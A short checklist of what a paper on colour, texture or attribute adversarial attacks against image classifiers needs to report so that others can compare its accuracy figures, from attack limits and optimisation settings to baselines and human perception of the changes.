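For others to compare an accuracy under a colour, texture or attribute attack, a paper needs to give:

- the exact network, its clean accuracy, and the norm and radius used in its training;
- the limit on every setting in stated units, including the colour space and what happens to values that pass the end of the scale;
- the loss, number of steps, step size and restarts, with a longer run to check whether accuracy is still falling;
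- the network on which the attack was optimised, and whether any wrong label counts as a success;
- the pictures tested, and how the score treats those that the network got wrong before the attack;
- the order of changes in a composite attack, and the accuracy under each change alone;
- the accuracy of a standard-trained network with the same architecture under the same attack;
- how often people notice the change, and how often they still give the altered picture its original label.
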